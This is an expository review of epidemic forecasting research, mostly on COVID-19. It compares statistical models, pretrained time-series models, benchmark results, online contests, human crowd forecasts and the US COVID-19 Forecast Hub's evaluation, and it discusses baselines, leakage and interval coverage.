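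*Forecasting COVID19 parameters using time-series*, which covers Saudi Arabia, the United States, Spain and Brazil, found exponential smoothing best. Its Saudi data covered only 91 days, from 2 March to 31 May 2020, and ended before the first wave peaked in June. Exponential smoothing had a root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) of 18.4, compared with 107.5 for an ARIMA model from an earlier paper. It also beat three versions of the LSTM neural network on cumulative US cases up to July 2020.

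*Prediction of global omicron pandemic using ARIMA, MLR, and Prophet models* compared ARIMA with a linear regression and Prophet, a forecasting program from Facebook that adds up a trend, seasonal patterns and holiday effects. It used worldwide daily cases up to February 2022, just after the Omicron peak, and ARIMA performed best. The comparison did not include a persistence forecast. The paper reports that ARIMA's curve overlapped with the observed one, but a persistence forecast's curve would have too.

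Studies favor different methods partly because they compare different ones. *Comparative Evaluation of the Multilayer Perceptron Approach with Conventional ARIMA* cites a study of Pakistan in which ARIMA beat three other models, and another in which an LSTM beat two other neural networks. These results don't show how the LSTM would have performed against ARIMA.

Researchers also tune some methods more carefully than others. The Saudi comparison attributes its result partly to a search for the best smoothing settings and to preprocessing of the data. Exponential smoothing with a linear trend gives the same forecasts as an ARIMA(0,2,2) model, so an ARIMA model fitted with equal care to the same data could have matched it. *Learning models for forecasting hospital resource utilization for COVID-19 patients in Canada* compared a neural network with an ARIMA(4,0,1) model, whose settings the researchers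 fixed in advance. That model does no differencing, so its forecasts tend to return to the past average, which is a disadvantage during a wave.

Measured accuracy also depends on the phase of the epidemic and the quantity being forecast. *Comparison of ARIMA, ETS, NNAR, TBATS and hybrid models* cites low percentage errors for ARIMA forecasts of cumulative cases in France, Italy and Spain after 15 April 2020. All three countries were past their first peak by then, so their cumulative counts were already levelling off.

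*Fitting Early Phases of the COVID-19 Outbreak* scored forecasts of total cases up to 31 May 2020, and compartmental models did badly. The SIR model's mean absolute error exceeded 40,000 cases for several fitting periods, and the compartmental models were least accurate when fitted to the first 30 days. They had to predict when the wave would end, which early counts can't determine, so the result is weak evidence of how well the same models would forecast the next week.

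Formal tests of forecast accuracy can be unreliable when the holdout period is short. *Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM for COVID-19 forecasting*, a 2025 comparison, found that a combination of ARIMA and LSTM was significantly more accurate than ARIMA alone in one test (Diebold-Mariano statistic 3.11, p = 0.021). These values are consistent with a test on seven forecasts. Most of the other differences in the paper were not significant.

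### How a pretrained model forecasts a new series

An autoregression estimates its weights from the series it will forecast, which is difficult when that series has only 30 values. A pretrained time-series model, also called a foundation model, avoids this step because its developers have already fitted its parameters to a very large collection of other series. Given the history of a new series, it calculates a forecast without changing any parameters. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls this zero-shot forecasting.

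Chronos, an early model of this kind from Amazon, forecasts numbers in much the same way that a language model predicts words. It rescales the numbers and sorts them into a fixed set of bins, which it treats as words (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*). If the last three counts were 400, 600 and 800, for example, dividing by their average would give 0.67, 1 and 1.33. Counts of 40, 60 and 80 would give the same values, so the model can apply what it learned from series with small counts to series with large ones. It then assigns a probability to each bin for the next value. To forecast further ahead, it draws a value using these probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats the calculation. Many such runs give a range of forecasts.

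The history therefore takes the place of the fitting used in other methods. During training, the model had to predict what followed many kinds of rises, falls and cycles, and the history indicates which of these the new series resembles. Some theorists interpret this as an implicit form of Bayesian inference, in which each new value makes some continuations more likely and others less likely.

### EpiCastBench: 40 datasets and 15 models

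*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of the recent comparisons. It uses 40 public datasets, including 21 on COVID-19 and nine on dengue. Each dataset has 60 to 2,088 observations, and most contain a separate series for each state or province. The 15 models included a persistence forecast, methods based on decision trees such as random forest and XGBoost, several neural networks, and two pretrained models, Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM.

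The main score was the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a method's mean absolute error by that of a one-step persistence forecast on the training data. Chronos-2 and TimesFM had the lowest median errors at every horizon and on every measure. TimesFM had the best average rank at the longest horizon and Chronos-2 at the two shorter ones, but the differences between them were not significant. XGBoost, random forest and a network called KAN came next. They were competitive at the shortest horizon but fell behind at longer ones.

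The pretrained models' lead was less consistent on small datasets with many zeros, where conventional machine learning sometimes did better, particularly at the shortest horizon. The Mexican Zika data, for example, cover 136 weeks, and 75% of the values are zero. Pretrained models did best on airborne diseases and influenza, while classical models did better on the irregular outbreaks of mosquito-borne diseases.

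The benchmark is less informative about next week's count than its size suggests, because "short-term" means the next seven days for daily data but four weeks for weekly data and six months for monthly data. Persistence had the highest median error, but 19 of the 40 datasets are daily. For these, persistence repeats the last day's count for the whole week, so a low Sunday count lowers all seven forecasts. Repeating the count from the same weekday a week earlier would have been a harder baseline to beat.

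Panja and colleagues describe their test as fixed-origin in one place and rolling-window in another. If they scored only the end of each series, most of the COVID-19 results come from late in the pandemic, because 13 of the 21 series end between October 2022 and May 2024. They scored only single-number forecasts, so the benchmark does not show whether any model's intervals were reliable.

Two other tests of pretrained models agree with parts of this result. *Chronos-2* (2026) compared the model, without any fitting, with the ensemble from RespiCast, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control's forecast hub for respiratory diseases. The model did better than the ensemble at the longer horizons, especially for acute respiratory infections. *EpiGuard* (2026) found Chronos-2 among the top three pretrained models on both Chinese and US disease data, but no model was consistently the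 best.

### Influenza with twenty years of history

Pretrained models did worse when the models they were compared with had a long history to learn from. Jafari and colleagues compared 17 deep-learning models and ARIMA on about 20 years of weekly US data for ten regions. They forecast the percentage of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness, not case counts. They state that they used each series as it stood on the forecast date to avoid leakage.

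| Model | Mean squared error, 1 week ahead | Mean squared error, 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| MultiFoundationCore, a combination of pretrained models | 0.118 | 0.627 |
| LSTM forecasting one week at a time | 0.121 | 0.829 |
| PatchTST, pretrained on hospital admissions | 0.124 | 0.678 |
| PatchTST, trained on influenza-like illness only | 0.129 | 0.722 |
| ARIMA | 0.145 | 1.981 |
| Chronos (the best version tested) | 0.151 | 1.247 |
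| TimeLLM, an adapted language model | 0.394 | 1.050 |

One week ahead, the best model's root mean squared error was about 10% smaller than ARIMA's. Four weeks ahead, it was 44% smaller. ARIMA and the one-week-at-a-time LSTM use their own forecasts as input for later weeks, so early errors grow. Most of the better models at four weeks predict all four weeks at once.

PatchTST is a neural network that processes a time series in short blocks. Training it first on hospital admissions reduced its error by 4% at one week and 6% at four weeks. Training it first on unrelated data, such as road traffic, improved accuracy at four weeks but not at one. Retraining it more often improved accuracy at three and four weeks but not at one.

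Chronos was less accurate than ARIMA at one week, which seems to contradict *EpiCastBench*, but the two tests differed. Jafari and colleagues tested earlier versions of Chronos without fitting them to influenza data, while PatchTST and the LSTM had been trained on two decades of it. In *EpiCastBench*, the trained models used default settings, and some were trained on only 60 observations. Pretraining helps most when there is little history, as at the start of a new epidemic. Small models also do better when the history is short. With only about three years of hospital admissions, a tiny LSTM beat PatchTST and every other model that used admissions alone.

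Jafari and colleagues developed the winning combination themselves, and their table has no persistence forecast. Their results also depended heavily on the test period. PatchTST's one-week error was 0.129 in the main test but 0.055 in a separate test on the last six months of data.

### Wastewater forecasts

*COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (Alhassan, Karami and colleagues, 2025) tests forecasts of the CDC's wastewater viral activity level, which measures how far the amount of virus in sewage is above its usual level. The rolling-origin test used 133 weekly origins from March 2022 to September 2024. Wastewater data do not depend on who gets tested, and they became more important as US case reporting ended.

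The 11 models made each forecast from only the latest ten weeks of data. Seven came from the "sub-epidemic" framework, which describes a wave as the sum of overlapping growth curves that each level off. A version with two curves has seven parameters, which is a lot to estimate from ten values, so the researchers also averaged the best two or three versions. The other four models were ARIMA, Prophet, a straight line and a generalized additive model (GAM), which fits a smooth curve through the recent data.

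Nationally, ARIMA had the best WIS one week ahead (0.35), followed by the GAM (0.37) and the average of three sub-epidemic models (0.38). At three weeks, the order reversed, with the sub-epidemic average at 0.56 and ARIMA at 0.61. The sub-epidemic average also had the best coverage, though its 95% intervals contained only 91% of outcomes at one week and 84% at four.

Not all regions followed this pattern. In the South, ARIMA had the lowest errors at three and four weeks as well, while in the West the sub-epidemic average was best even at one week. Alhassan and colleagues note that the leading models' scores partly overlap, and the differences at one week are small enough to be due to chance.

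The baseline was a straight line fitted to the last ten weeks, which continues in the wrong direction after every peak. The sub-epidemic average's error was 46% lower than the baseline's at one week, but that figure cannot be compared with a hub score relative to persistence. The whole series came from a single data release in October 2024, so the models may have used values that the CDC revised after the forecast date.

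### Adding knowledge of how epidemics behave

The sub-epidemic models level off by design. Gibson and colleagues developed epimodulation, which gives any forecasting method this property. They multiply each forecast by e^(−θ × the sum of the forecasts through that week), where θ is a number estimated from the method's past errors. The multiplier imitates the loss of susceptible people in an SIR model. If growth extrapolation gives 1,000, 1,250, 1,563 and 1,953 cases and θ is 0.0001, the adjusted forecasts are 905, 998, 1,067 and 1,097.

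Researchers tested the method on US COVID-19 hospital admissions from October 2020 to September 2023. It reduced the mean absolute error of four-week-ahead forecasts from ARIMA, exponential smoothing and a spline by 11% to 15%. For one-week-ahead forecasts, it reduced the error of ARIMA by 4% and of exponential smoothing by 6%, but increased the error of the spline by 2%. Most of the benefit came around peaks. The method cannot help with a first wave until growth begins to slow, because before then the best estimate of its parameter θ is zero.

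The method of analogues forecasts an outbreak by finding past outbreaks that resembled it and looking at what happened next. It needs a library of past outbreaks, which a new disease lacks. Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting*, filled the library with simulated outbreaks instead. They generated SIR curves with reproduction numbers from about 1.1 to 19.2, joined several to make multiple waves, and added noise.

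The method compares the week-to-week changes in the last five weekly counts with the changes in stretches of the same length in the library. Suppose the last five counts were 500, 540, 600, 690 and 800, so the changes were 40, 60, 90 and 110. A simulated stretch with changes of 35, 65, 85 and 120 has a distance of 5 + 5 + 5 + 10 = 25. If the simulated count then rose by 130, that stretch gives a forecast of 930. The method ranks all 18,387 stretches by distance and takes the median of the forecasts from the closest 4,422. That is almost a quarter of the library, so each forecast reflects many roughly similar curves instead of a few close matches.

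Murph and colleagues chose these settings using a separate set of simulated outbreaks. The forecast ranges come from a negative binomial distribution, whose spread the method estimates from its own recent errors.

The researchers then forecast COVID-19 cases in US states from August 2020 to March 2023, one to four weeks ahead, using the data available on each forecast date. They compared the method with each hub model on the dates, states and horizons that the model had covered. It had a lower mean absolute error than about 78% of 57 models and a lower WIS than about 76% of 54. Many hub models did worse than persistence, so a harder test is to compare the method with ten that had at least roughly matched the baseline. It beat at least half of those on both measures for every end date the researchers chose after October 2020. Its prediction intervals contained the observed counts about as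 often as they should, though slightly too rarely for intervals of 80% and above.

### Training on simulated outbreaks

Members of the same group later used simulated outbreaks to train neural networks. In *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026) tested four versions on weekly COVID-19 cases in US states from June 2020 to December 2022. One version was trained on real data for other respiratory diseases, two on simulated data and one on both. None was trained on COVID-19 data.

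All the versions beat persistence, with a relative WIS between 0.63 and 0.77. Training on simulated data gave better forecasts than training on real data, and training on both was better still. This order mostly held when every version had the same number of training examples, so the amount of data did not explain it. The researchers suspected that COVID-19 looked more like the simulations than like older respiratory diseases. To check, they trained a program to tell simulated series from real ones. It classified more than 90% of COVID-19 series, which it had not seen in training, as simulated.

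Forecasting each variant's cases separately and adding up the results improved the scores of every version, mainly just before and during declines. At the peak of the Omicron wave in New Mexico, the variant forecasts correctly dropped steeply, while forecasts of the total stayed flat or fell slightly.

Other groups have also trained models on simulations. *Reservoir* (2026) describes a large collection of simulated outbreaks and Mantis, a model trained only on those outbreaks and now used by public health agencies in several countries. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) reports that a model trained on simulated epidemics beat general pretrained models on diseases it had not seen. *A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting* uses simulations to learn how much weight to give each model in an ensemble.

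### Hindsight and overlapping training data

Tests on past data are most convincing when they compare two versions of one method, because any advantage from hindsight applies to both. Osthus and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they found that simulated data helped. Comparisons with forecasts that other teams made in real time are less reliable.

From July 2020 to December 2021, the US hub's ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.81, and four of Osthus and colleagues' eight models did better. But two of the four used variant data that was not yet available when the forecasts would have been made. All eight used finalised case counts, whereas the hub's teams had only the first published versions. Osthus and colleagues say the comparison is not a strict head-to-head test.

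Murph and colleagues avoided the problem of revised data but still had some benefit of hindsight. They never trained their method on real counts, but throughout its development they knew how accurately it forecast them, which could have influenced their design choices. They also had far more time than teams working during the pandemic, and they do not claim that their method is better than the hub's models. Osthus and colleagues acknowledge a subtler form of hindsight, since the people who built their simulator after the pandemic already knew how COVID-19 had behaved.

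A general pretrained model's training data may include the outcomes it is tested on. Every series in *EpiCastBench* ends by May 2024, and Amazon released Chronos-2 in October 2025. Chronos-2's training data could therefore contain some of those series, or others that followed the same waves, such as deaths or hospital admissions. That would give the model an advantage even if the user supplies only data from before the forecast date. Researchers can avoid this by scoring only weeks after the model's training data end, or by training a model only on data from before the epidemic, as Osthus and colleagues did.

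## Published track records, online contests and human forecasters, 2020–2021

In 2020 and 2021, small teams, contest entrants and volunteers published COVID-19 forecasts before the outcomes were known. Later data could not leak into these forecasts, as it can in tests on past data, but most of the track records are short, and the forecasters often chose their own target, horizon and scoring method.

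### Exponential smoothing in early 2020

The forecasting researchers Fotios Petropoulos and Spyros Makridakis began posting forecasts of total confirmed cases worldwide on Twitter at the end of January 2020, when they had only ten days of data. Every ten days they forecast the total ten days later. *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19* gives the results of the first four rounds.

They used exponential smoothing with a multiplicative trend, which smooths the daily growth ratio instead of the daily increase. For example, with a level of 800 and a smoothed ratio of 1.02, the forecast for ten days ahead is 800 × 1.02¹⁰, or about 975. An additive trend sometimes fitted the data better by standard statistical criteria, but they chose the multiplicative one because they thought it safer to forecast too many cases than too few.

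| Forecast date | Forecast total | Actual total | Error as a share of the total | Error as a share of new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 209,000 | 43,000 | 388% | about 500% |
| 10 February | 81,000 | 75,000 | 7.7% | about 18% |
| 20 February | 83,000 | 88,000 | 6.2% | about 40% |
| 1 March | 112,000 | 127,000 | 12.1% | about 40% |

The last column gives the same errors as a share of the cases added during the ten days, using a total of about 10,000 for 31 January. The third forecast has the smallest error relative to the total, but it missed about two-fifths of the new cases. For that period, a forecast of no new cases anywhere would have been only about 15% below the actual total.

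A harder test is to compare exponential smoothing with a forecast that the next ten days will bring as many new cases as the last ten. That simple forecast would have missed the total by about 1,000 cases in the second round, 20,000 in the third and 26,000 in the fourth. Exponential smoothing missed by 5,800, 5,500 and 15,400, so it was closer in two of the three rounds. Three rounds on one series are too few to show that it is the better method.

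On 13 February China began to include patients diagnosed without a laboratory test, which added cases to the total. This also helped the second forecast, which was still too high but would have had a larger error without the added cases.

The later misses came from combining epidemics that were moving in opposite directions. Growth in China was slowing while South Korea, Iran and Italy were having their first large outbreaks, and a single smoothed trend followed the slowdown. For their fifth round, Petropoulos and Makridakis tried forecasting China and the rest of the world separately. This hardly changed the central forecast (207,000 instead of 210,000) but made the range considerably narrower.

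All four outcomes fell inside the 90% intervals, which were very wide. In the fourth round the model gave a 5% chance of more than 613,000 cases, almost five times the number that occurred.

### A local trend that can bend quickly

*Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data* (Doornik, Castle and Hendry, 2021) describes forecasts that the three econometricians published about four times a week from mid-March 2020. The forecasts looked no more than seven days ahead and eventually covered some 50 countries, the US states and more than 300 English local authorities.

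Their method works on the logarithm of the cumulative count. Within a short moving window, it starts with many candidate straight-line segments, and a selection algorithm keeps the few that the data support. It averages these into a trend that can bend sharply, and separates the trend from the weekly reporting pattern and an irregular remainder. It then forecasts the trend and the remainder, damping the growth, and reuses the previous week's reporting pattern.

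This method cannot predict a lockdown or a new variant. Once growth has changed, though, a few days of data at the new rate are enough for it to select a new segment, whereas a single curve fitted to the whole epidemic would keep averaging the old growth with the new. A second version makes a forecast from each of the last four data points, shifts the results to match the latest count and averages them, so a single odd day has less influence.

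Fast adaptation also makes the method vulnerable to errors in the data. In June 2020 Chile revised its case count without at first correcting the earlier days, so the data seemed to show a sudden surge and the forecasts rose sharply. The weekly pattern in the data also caused problems. Doornik and colleagues had not expected it and added it to their model only in July. The Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose forecasts they used for comparison, did so in November. Until then, the Los Alamos forecasts of deaths in Brazil were too low when they started from a Monday and too high when they started from a Thursday.

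Doornik and colleagues compared their one-week-ahead forecasts with those the CDC had collected for US states. The table gives the median absolute error as a percentage of the cumulative count.

| | Deaths, May–July 2020 | Deaths, August 2020–January 2021 | Cases, August 2020–January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-ranked model | 1.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Ensemble | 1.72 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Doornik and colleagues, main forecast | 1.87 | 0.97 | 1.34 |
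| Doornik and colleagues, averaged forecast | 1.91 | 0.89 | 1.37 |
| Average of all models | 2.92 | 1.16 | 1.37 |

For deaths, their main forecast ranked fourth of 16 models in the early period, and their averaged forecast ranked sixth of 30 in the later period. For cases, the main forecast ranked 19th of 29. The differences look tiny because these percentages refer to cumulative counts, but the main forecast's median error in cases was 4,330, about a third larger than the ensemble's 3,190.

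The comparison is only approximate, since the models covered different dates and states. Doornik and colleagues also downloaded new data on the day they published, while some other teams' models took longer to run. Doornik and colleagues' 80% intervals for cases were too narrow or too low, since 27% of outcomes fell above them, when 10% should have.

Doornik and colleagues compared their forecasts with those from Los Alamos for the same dates and places, covering six Latin American countries from May to December 2020. Los Alamos was more accurate one day ahead. Seven days ahead, the median error for cases was 1.01% for Doornik and colleagues and 1.20% for Los Alamos, but the mean errors were almost equal, at 3.06% and 3.14%. Much of the small advantage at seven days probably came from the weekly pattern in the case counts.

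### The Kaggle contests

Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, ran five COVID-19 forecasting contests in the spring of 2020. Entrants forecast confirmed cases and deaths for about 300 countries, states and provinces at least 30 days ahead, and Kaggle scored the forecasts as the real counts came in. One contest, *COVID19 Global Forecasting (Week 4)* (2020), covered 15 April to 14 May. Kaggle also hoped the entries would help identify what affects the rate of transmission.

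*DSBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI data-science agents, reprints the rules of one of the early contests. The targets were cumulative counts, and the score was the root mean squared logarithmic error:

RMSLE = √(average of (log(forecast + 1) − log(actual + 1))²)

Kaggle calculated the root mean squared logarithmic error separately for cases and deaths and averaged the two. If a region with 100,000 cases adds 15,000 in a month when an entrant expected 30,000, the logarithmic error is 0.12. If a region goes from 10 cases to 100 when the entrant expected 50, the error is 0.68. Squaring makes the second region count about 30 times as much as the first, so places at the start of their outbreaks largely decided the ranking.

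The training data ran to 18 March 2020 and overlapped by a week with the forecast period. The initial public leaderboard covered this overlap, so an entrant could do well on it by copying known values, and only scores for the later weeks measured forecasting accuracy.

In *Backtesting the predictability of COVID-19*, Gordeev, Singer and colleagues (2020), data scientists at the software company H2O.ai, describe the methods that did well in the contests. At least one of them finished in the top five of every contest. Good entries included decision-tree models, neural networks, autoregressions and fitted curves, with simple models at first and more ensembles later. Judgement also mattered. The winner of the fifth contest described the solution as a tree model "with some adjustments", and Marios Michailidis, one of the H2O.ai team, titled an account of the same contest "Some ml, a lot of judgement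 and luck".

The H2O.ai team used versions of one simple model in all five contests. It estimates each region's growth rate from recent days, giving the latest days more weight, and then reduces that rate over the forecast period at the same speed for all regions. Regions with very few cases get a default growth rate.

After the contests, Gordeev and colleagues tested the model on 253 regions with data from 22 January to 22 June 2020, moving the forecast origin forward one day at a time. They compared it with a compartmental model and a baseline that kept the cumulative total at its last value. In early March, both models' seven-day-ahead forecasts had errors near 1.3 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of almost four in the total. The errors fell to about 0.4 later in March, a factor of 1.5, and to between 0.1 and 0.2 by June.

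Gordeev and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to having more data, but the error of the baseline, which isn't trained on data, fell at the same time. As totals grow, each week's new cases become a smaller share of them, so the total gets easier to forecast. The compartmental model did worse than the baseline in regions with very few cases, but both models beat the baseline once a region had reached 1,000 cases. The team also tested the final version of its contest model, which it had developed as data from many of the same weeks came in.

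The contests provide little evidence about how well the same methods would forecast later waves. All five took place during the first months of the pandemic, when many countries were imposing restrictions and growth was slowing. Assuming that growth always decays worked well in that period, but it would miss every later resurgence. Each contest covered at least 30 days and they started close together, so their scoring periods overlapped and they provide far fewer than five independent tests.

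Zindi, an African data science platform, ran a similar contest for deaths with an even longer horizon. Entries closed on 19 April 2020, and the final score depended on deaths up to 8 June, seven weeks later, according to Zindi's *Your Final Submission + Competition Closing* (2020). Of the 935 people who joined, 51 were active. According to Zindi's *Meet Mathurin Aché, winner of the Predict the Spread of COVID-19 Challenge*, the winner found the contest two days before it closed, having just competed on Kaggle, and averaged six tree models inspired by the Kaggle winners. The two platforms used different metrics, so the win is some evidence that the approach did not depend on Kaggle's metric, although both contests took place in the same spring.

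### The dispute over whether forecasting failed

In June 2020, while these contests were being scored, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and the statisticians Cripps and Tanner published a critical post titled *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. They pointed out that experienced modellers had drawn early parallels with the Spanish flu, which killed more than 50 million people at an average age of 28. By 8 June 2020, COVID-19 had killed about 410,000, with a median age of about 80. Their other examples of failed forecasts included predictions of how many hospital and intensive care beds would be needed.

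Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner blamed failures in epidemic forecasting on poor data, wrong assumptions, estimates that changed greatly with small changes in the inputs, groupthink and selective reporting, among other causes. They did not expect forecasting to be abandoned, and thought some of the problems could be fixed, for instance by carefully modelling the full range of outcomes.

The essayist and risk analyst Nassim Taleb disagreed with both sides. He objected to giving a single number for a quantity whose extreme values are too frequent to ignore. On that view, a point forecast of a pandemic's death toll is a mistake even if it turns out to be close. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) explains that the institute invited each side to expand its argument for the institute's journal. *(Some) forecasting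 for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), a blog post about the two papers, noted that both distrust the experts favoured by the media.

Some modellers replied that critics were treating scenarios as forecasts. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* answers a similar criticism from the public health professor Vikram Patel by arguing that the largest death tolls were worst cases that assumed nobody intervened. People who hear a dire prediction may also change their behaviour and so prevent it. This is a fair defence of the models, but such projections cannot count as successful forecasts.

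The criticism is strongest for long horizons. Doornik and colleagues, who defend forecasting, examined projections of deaths in Brazil and the United Kingdom more than three months ahead from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), and six-week projections for Brazil from Los Alamos. The projections were very far from the later counts, and their intervals gave little indication that the errors could be so large. Doornik and colleagues concluded that forecasters cannot predict as far ahead as they think, partly because few models allow for unexpected events.

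The critics' main examples concern the toll of an entire pandemic or peak demand for hospital beds, which depend on when growth stops. A one-week forecast depends mostly on current growth, so these criticisms do not show that one-week forecasts fail. Gordeev and colleagues accepted that bad models can do harm but argued that testing models properly at each stage of an outbreak would show how far to trust them.

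Later evidence on one- to four-week forecasts was less favourable than that defence suggests. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* compared the case forecasts with government counts and found that about two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming no change, and about one-third did worse than a simple linear trend. The study used percentage error, which favours low forecasts, but a model that doesn't improve on last week's count is a problem on any measure. So the critics had a point about many individual models, though their own examples did not test it.

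### People against models

Many modellers adjust their results by hand. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, by a group based mainly at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, tested how well people forecast without a model. From October 2020 to March 2021, volunteers used a web application to forecast weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. The application showed them data such as the number of tests, along with a persistence forecast whose median and range they could adjust. The researchers averaged the volunteers' quantiles into a crowd forecast and submitted it to the German and Polish hub.

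Thirty-two people took part, and 17 described themselves as experts in forecasting or epidemiology. Each crowd forecast combined predictions from a median of six people. Most people took part only once, and the only two who submitted every week had also written the study. The researchers compared the crowd's forecasts with an ensemble of the other teams' models and with their own unadjusted renewal model.

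Bosse, Abbott and colleagues repeated the exercise in the United Kingdom from May to August 2021, adding cash prizes and a public leaderboard (*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, 2024). Ninety people took part, 21 of them self-described experts, and a median of 17 forecast each week. The table gives the WIS relative to the hub ensemble for forecasts two weeks ahead, the horizon both studies focused on. A value below 1 means the forecasts scored better than the ensemble.

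| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland, crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Germany and Poland, renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| UK, crowd, natural scale | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| UK, crowd, log scale | 0.91 | 0.97 |

In both Germany and Poland, the crowd forecast cases better than the ensemble at every horizon, including one week ahead. The crowd's advantage over the renewal model probably came partly from combining several people's forecasts, since the renewal model was a single forecast. But this does not explain why the crowd also beat the ensemble, which itself combined five models on average.

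The crowd did worse on deaths, perhaps because deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, a relationship that a model can calculate but people may struggle to judge by eye. A simple model that predicted deaths from earlier cases had a relative WIS of 1.22, slightly better than the crowd's 1.26, and beat the crowd at the shorter horizons.

Human forecasters were also much too confident. The crowd's 90% intervals for cases in Germany and Poland contained only 55% of outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. Participants barely widened their ranges for later weeks. Their central forecasts were good enough to make up for this overconfidence in the score.

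In the UK, whether the hub ensemble or the crowd scored better depends on the scale. Because the ensemble tended to forecast fewer cases than the crowd, its penalties stayed low when cases fell after the peak. On the log scale, its failure to anticipate the earlier rise counted for more, and the crowd scored better. Four weeks ahead, however, the ensemble scored better on both scales. The ensemble included the crowd's own forecasts, so the true difference between people and models may be larger than the scores suggest.

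### What a person can add at a turning point

No forecaster in the German and Polish study predicted Germany's November 2020 peak in cases. The renewal model overshot the most because it carried the recent growth forward. The crowd and the ensemble overshot less. Afterwards, the crowd adapted the quickest and the ensemble the slowest. The volunteers may have known that Germany had announced a partial lockdown, which took effect on 2 November, and had tightened its testing criteria on 11 November. Models fitted only to case counts do not use this information. The crowd was also the quickest to adapt in Poland that month.

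In the UK study, knowing about current events did not always help forecasters. Cases peaked on 17 July 2021, two days before the government lifted the last restrictions in England, which gave forecasters a good reason to expect more infections. All the methods greatly overpredicted cases for the next three weeks. Other influences, such as the end of the European football championship, may have pushed cases down. On the natural scale, the crowd's average score depended heavily on the forecasts made on 19 July for the week ending 31 July.

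Bosse and colleagues also asked participants to forecast the reproduction number, which a renewal model then converted into cases and deaths. On the log scale, this method did about as well for cases as forecasting them directly (relative WIS 0.93 against 0.96). On the natural scale it did worse (1.20 against 1.03), because its forecasts around the peak were higher. For deaths, its relative WIS was about 2 on both scales. Participants could not see the deaths that their forecasts implied, and the model assumed a constant ratio of deaths to cases while vaccination and the Delta variant were changing it.

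Expertise made little difference in the UK study. For cases two weeks ahead, an ensemble of experts scored slightly better than one of non-experts, and an ensemble of both groups scored better than either. For deaths, the experts did better on the natural scale but worse on the log scale. The groups were small, and participants classified themselves as experts or non-experts.

Two earlier comparisons had similar results. McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022), in *Chimeric forecasting*, worked with the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Good Judgment to combine human and computational forecasts of COVID-19. The human ensemble performed about as well as the models for cases and worse for deaths. Bosse and colleagues also cite a study in which people beat models in two US influenza seasons but did worse in the 2014/15 chikungunya outbreak in the Americas, where the disease was largely new and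 people had little experience to draw on.

All these experiments were short, and it is hard to keep people forecasting. In the UK experiment, the median participant forecast once, and the authors made 22% of the 535 forecasts. The COVID-19 hubs, by contrast, received forecasts continuously for almost three years.

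## Real-time forecasts of COVID-19 cases in the United States

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting case forecasts in July 2020, and its archive became the largest record of predictions made before the counts were known. Lopez and colleagues, a CDC-led group that included many of the forecasters, published the fullest evaluation of those forecasts in 2024.

### What the evaluation covered

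Between 28 July 2020 and 21 December 2021, 67 teams submitted almost 15 million case forecasts. Of these, 9.7 million met the inclusion rules described earlier, which also required county-level models to cover at least 75% of counties.

| Scale | Models that qualified | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| National | 22 | 5,136 |
| States, territories and Washington, DC | 23 | 280,132 |
| Counties | 15 | 9,415,460 |

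County forecasts make up 97% of the 9.7 million total, although the paper's abstract describes all of the forecasts as state-level. Most of the main findings come from the much smaller sets of national and state forecasts and from forecasts for the 628 most populous counties.

The evaluation covered 26 models from 24 teams. Two were naive models (the hub's persistence baseline and a random walk that first removes outliers) and four were ensembles. Twelve models used demographic data, seven used hospital data and seven used data on people's movements. Only three assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period.

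Lopez and colleagues scored the forecasts against the weekly counts compiled by Johns Hopkins University. They used interval coverage and relative WIS.

### How many models beat the baseline

Seven of 22 models beat the persistence baseline on relative WIS for states and territories, and 11 did so nationally. Six models beat it at both levels: LNQ-ens1, the hub's median ensemble, USC-SIkJalpha, a growth-rate model from Los Alamos, Microsoft's DeepSTIA and Columbia University's CU-select.

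Lopez and colleagues write in their abstract that most case forecasts outperformed a naive baseline, but in their discussion that few teams did. The number of models that beat the baseline does not support the abstract's claim. For states, about two-thirds of the models (15) failed to beat it, the same share that an earlier comparison found using percentage error. The seven that succeeded included the hub's own ensemble, which combines the other teams' forecasts.

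Only LNQ-ens1 and the hub ensemble did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory. The baseline was harder to beat in places such as Colorado, Kansas and Puerto Rico than in places such as Mississippi and West Virginia, but scores varied more between models than between places.

The ensemble had a modest advantage in forecasting cases. In the comparison by Osthus and colleagues, its relative WIS was 0.81 for cases and 0.61 for deaths, with lower scores being better.

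### Intervals that were too narrow

The worst model's 95% intervals contained only 23% of outcomes. LNQ-ens1 was the only model whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes nationally, in states and in large counties. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any scale.

Combining models reduced overconfidence but did not eliminate it. Only LNQ-ens1 and a model from Johns Hopkins and the University of North Carolina had better coverage than the hub ensemble.

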